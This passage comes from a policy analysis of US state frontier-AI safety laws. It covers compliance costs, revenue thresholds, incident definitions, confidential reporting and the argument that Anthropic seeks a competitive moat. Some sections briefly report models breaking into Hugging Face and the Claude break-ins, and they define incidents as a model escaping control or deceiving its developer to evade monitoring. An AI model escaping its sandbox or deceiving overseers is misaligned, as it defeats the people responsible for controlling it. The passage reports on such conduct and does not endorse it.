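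The cost of all this is hard to judge, because two of the nearest published estimates are for rules about automated decisions, not frontier models. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports California's official estimate of $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year for one set of rules. The estimate assumes 240 to 360 hours of work at a programmer's rate of $91.14 an hour. The assessors based the hours partly on their own judgement and included nothing for outside evaluators or investigators.

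Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used four large language models to estimate that a different bill, AB 1018, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year. Because of this method, and because Rinehart is a critic of the bill, the estimate is weak evidence even about AB 1018, but the annual range can serve as a rough trial figure.

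If an audit cost $210,000, the earlier estimate for the labour in METR's long assessment of Anthropic, it would raise the higher figure to $810,000. Illinois's audit might cost less because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. The total would be much higher if the developer had no oversight staff and had to hire the $12 million team from the earlier invented example.

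If crossing the threshold costs C a year and the developer keeps a share g of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs this much extra revenue to recover the cost:

C/g

The next table assumes that g is 20 per cent.

| Yearly cost of crossing | Share of $510 million revenue | Extra revenue needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (Rinehart's lower figure) | 0.04% | $1 million |
| $810,000 (his higher figure plus an audit) | 0.16% | $4 million |
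| $12 million (a complete new team) | 2.4% | $60 million |

In the last case, a developer would make more profit with revenue of $500 million than with $550 million, so it might turn customers away to stay below the threshold. In the first two, crossing the threshold would make little difference to it. Those two cases are probably more realistic for most companies, because a developer with a frontier model and half a billion dollars in sales will usually have safety staff already. Its customers may have asked for them long before the law required them.

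The step also matters less to a developer that is growing fast. One growing by 50 per cent a year would add $250 million in revenue in the year after it reached $500 million, enough to cover even the cost of a new team. A slow-growing developer can't avoid the duties by splitting in two, because the states combine the revenue of companies under common control. For the same reason, a small laboratory that has trained a frontier model becomes a large frontier developer as soon as a big company buys it.

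The details of each law can still favour the largest firms above the threshold. New York and Illinois charge large developers "pro rata" for the cost of running the scheme, but neither law specifies the basis for dividing it. Suppose the scheme costs $10 million a year and is funded by ten developers with total revenue of $200 billion. A developer with revenue of $510 million would pay $1 million if the cost were split equally, but about $25,500 if it were split in proportion to revenue. A maximum fine of $1 million also favours the largest firms, since it is 0.2 per cent of the smaller developer's revenue but only about 0.002 per cent of $47 billion, Anthropic's annualised revenue in the spring of 2026.

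The laws help newcomers somewhat by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks. A company approaching the threshold can study several of these and adapt what suits it.

### Revenue, computing power or spending?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a threshold based on computing power catches harmless companies and misses dangerous ones. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will exceed any fixed number of calculations. A developer can also make a smaller model more capable by training it better or letting it run longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

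Computing power is also hard to count. Legislators have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the computing used to generate training data. If two states decide differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Developers would also have a reason to choose the counting method that kept them below the threshold. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports a similar complaint from Chamber of Progress, an industry group, about tests based on the cost of computing.

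Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large companies instead of particular models, using a test such as yearly spending on AI research. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. The state laws partly adopt this approach by adding the revenue test, but their most demanding duties don't apply to a start-up that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. A spending test would cover that start-up and still exempt the $60 million developer.

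California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, so a small developer can't count on staying exempt.

### What counts as an incident

The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

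1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real. That means a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon, carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
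3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

This definition is narrow. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under this definition only if its models had deceived it as the fourth category describes. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people and injured about 25, so it would fall short of the second category even if ChatGPT had contributed. The chikungunya request at Anthropic caused no known harm, so it wouldn't count either. The theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if someone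 is hurt.

The EU code's definition is much broader. Developers have two days to report their model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber security breach, including the theft of weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) notes that developers that refuse to sign the code must still report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, because the AI Act itself requires it.

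A first report to one of the states takes little work. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it briefly and, at least in California and New York, notes whether it involved internal use of the model. The deadline may be harder to meet. California allows 15 days from discovery, but New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A company with staff on call can meet these deadlines more easily than one whose only investigator is away.

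The EU asks for far more. The developer must update its first report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. An incident that took 20 weeks to resolve could require four or five updates. The developer must also trace the root cause, describe the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them, and explain which safeguards failed. Much of this is a fixed cost, because a small developer needs the same logs and expertise as a large one to explain what its model did.

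### Reports that stay with the regulator

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. Officials may share them with other parts of government, but the laws don't provide for sharing them with other developers.

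Other developers will mostly have to wait for yearly summaries, which combine incidents and remove names. California's first is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. If California reviewed an incident in February 2027, the public might not hear of it for 11 months. If there were only three incidents in a year, officials might also have to leave out most of the technical detail to avoid identifying the companies.

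A large developer that has an incident learns from its own investigation and may warn the other members of the Frontier Model Forum. Most small developers don't qualify for the Forum, so they can miss these warnings. They can also miss what large developers report to regulators, because reporting burdens the developer but does little to spread the knowledge.

Some secrecy is justified, because a report might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, and developers may be more candid if competitors can't read their reports. But regulators can share many lessons without the sensitive details. In the Claude break-ins, a configuration mistake had connected a supposedly isolated test to the real internet. A regulator could warn every developer about that mistake within days, without naming the company or explaining how the model broke in.

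New York's office has the power to do something like this, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional rules on reporting or publication, including for information gathered after an incident. If it published technical findings within weeks, a small developer in another state could use them for free. The EU's AI Office could help even more because it will receive the most detailed reports, but it would have to protect commercial secrets.

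### Provos's case against Anthropic

Laws that mainly require disclosure are unlikely to keep many companies out of the market. A law that made safety checks a condition of releasing a model could keep them out more easily. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) argues that Anthropic is asking for such a law.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals, and counts Anthropic's earlier proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, as one of the two least demanding. It was mostly about publishing safety practices. But by July 2026 Anthropic was calling disclosure insufficient, according to Provos, and had proposed a stronger federal framework.

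According to Provos, the newer framework would cover a developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would face regular reporting and outside evaluation, possibly by licensed evaluators. Courts could impose fines that rise with revenue, pause future releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

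Provos points out that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators. If the law required the same of every covered competitor, an expense Anthropic took on by choice would become a requirement for entering the market. Provos accepts that small laboratories would be exempt, but he argues that the exemption would end just as a well-funded challenger became a serious threat, and that the spending test could apply to a company before it had sold anything. Anthropic also proposes replacing the computing test with a capability test as training gets cheaper, which could widen the law's reach.

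Provos thinks the main competitive pressure comes from cheap open-weight models. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written for GLM 5.2, while Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Keeping models like GLM out of the American market would protect Anthropic's prices, whatever the company's motives. But Provos concedes that the proposed financial thresholds may spare GLM and its competitor Kimi, so this part of his argument depends on the later switch to a capability test. That switch would be hard to enforce against models already released, because nobody can recall published weights.

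Provos also doubts that a release gate would work. He cites a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Of those with access to frontier models, 5.2 per cent completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The models were from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about what newer ones can do. The harm to competition might be justified if a gate prevented a biological attack, but a gate that prevented nothing would only harm competition.

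Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, was weaker than Provos had feared in at least two ways. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A company that mainly wanted to keep competitors out would have had little reason to make models so hard to block. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

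One reply to Provos is that small firms would be exempt. That would help the $60 million developer, but not the well-funded challenger he has in mind. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, a $12 million oversight team would add 1.2 per cent to its costs, but delay could hurt it much more. If an evaluation held up its first product by a month, the company would spend about $83 million on research while it waited. It could avoid most of that delay if it found evaluators who could start before the model was finished.

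Another reply is that the rules would bind Anthropic too. A fine of 1 per cent of revenue would cost it $470 million on revenue of $47 billion, but would cost a developer with revenue of $500 million only $5 million. Anthropic could still gain from a rule that applied equally to everyone, because a company that already pays for most of the required work would have little more to pay, while its less careful competitors might have to pay a great deal (see the earlier discussion of raising rivals' costs). The gain would be larger if those competitors now spend little on safety.

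A rule can be justified even if a company would profit from it. A law requiring fire doors, for example, may save lives as well as benefit the companies that make them. The company's interest is still a good reason to check its evidence and to ask whether a rule that is easier on newcomers would work as well. Such a rule could let newcomers use an approved shared test instead of building their own, or set a deadline for evaluators so that a staff shortage couldn't delay a release indefinitely.

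### Who supported these laws?

Large AI developers were divided over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. This division suggests that safety laws are not simply a way for large developers to keep small ones out, since most large developers should then have supported the bill.

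The companies also disagreed about later rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked California to treat developers that met federal or European standards as compliant, and the final law allows something similar for incident reports if the state approves a federal standard. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In New York, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation doesn't establish OpenAI's position on the law.

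The California Legislature lists no AI developer among the sponsors of SB 53, which include the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action and Encode. The bills also became easier on large companies as they progressed. The California State Assembly considered a version of SB 53 that required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law made outside assessment optional. CSIS reports that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines by 90 per cent, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The same amendment replaced a test based on computing power with the $500 million revenue threshold.

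These facts count against a simple theory of regulatory capture, but a narrower one could still be right. The large developers have different businesses, so a rule that helps one may hurt another. Meta had more to lose from rules on open-weight models, while Anthropic sells to cautious businesses and already does much of what the laws require. CSIS found that modest proposals that mirrored industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed. Large developers may not have wanted high barriers, but most of them could meet the resulting duties cheaply.

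Anthropic's public positions can't show whether it supports regulation because it expects to profit or because it fears what AI could do, but the thresholds it proposes are better evidence. It would exempt developers with less than $500 million in AI revenue, unless they spend $1 billion on research. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would have little reason to propose that exemption. The proposal fits better with Provos's suspicion about well-funded challengers.

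### What Congress might change

The Trump administration wants a light federal law to replace state rules. According to CSIS, the administration's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and its March 2026 proposals asked Congress to override them. Illinois passed its law anyway (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A single federal standard would save money for every developer above the size threshold, and those just above it would save more relative to their size.

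The main AI bills in Congress in December 2026 would add to state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

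Schiff's bill comes closest to what Provos fears, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A large developer could keep selling its existing models while it waited, but a challenger might have nothing else to sell. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. That could help a newcomer if the government paid for the evaluators and the newcomer could show their findings to customers. The same draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. A frontier developer would be large enough to survive a claim that could bankrupt a small company.
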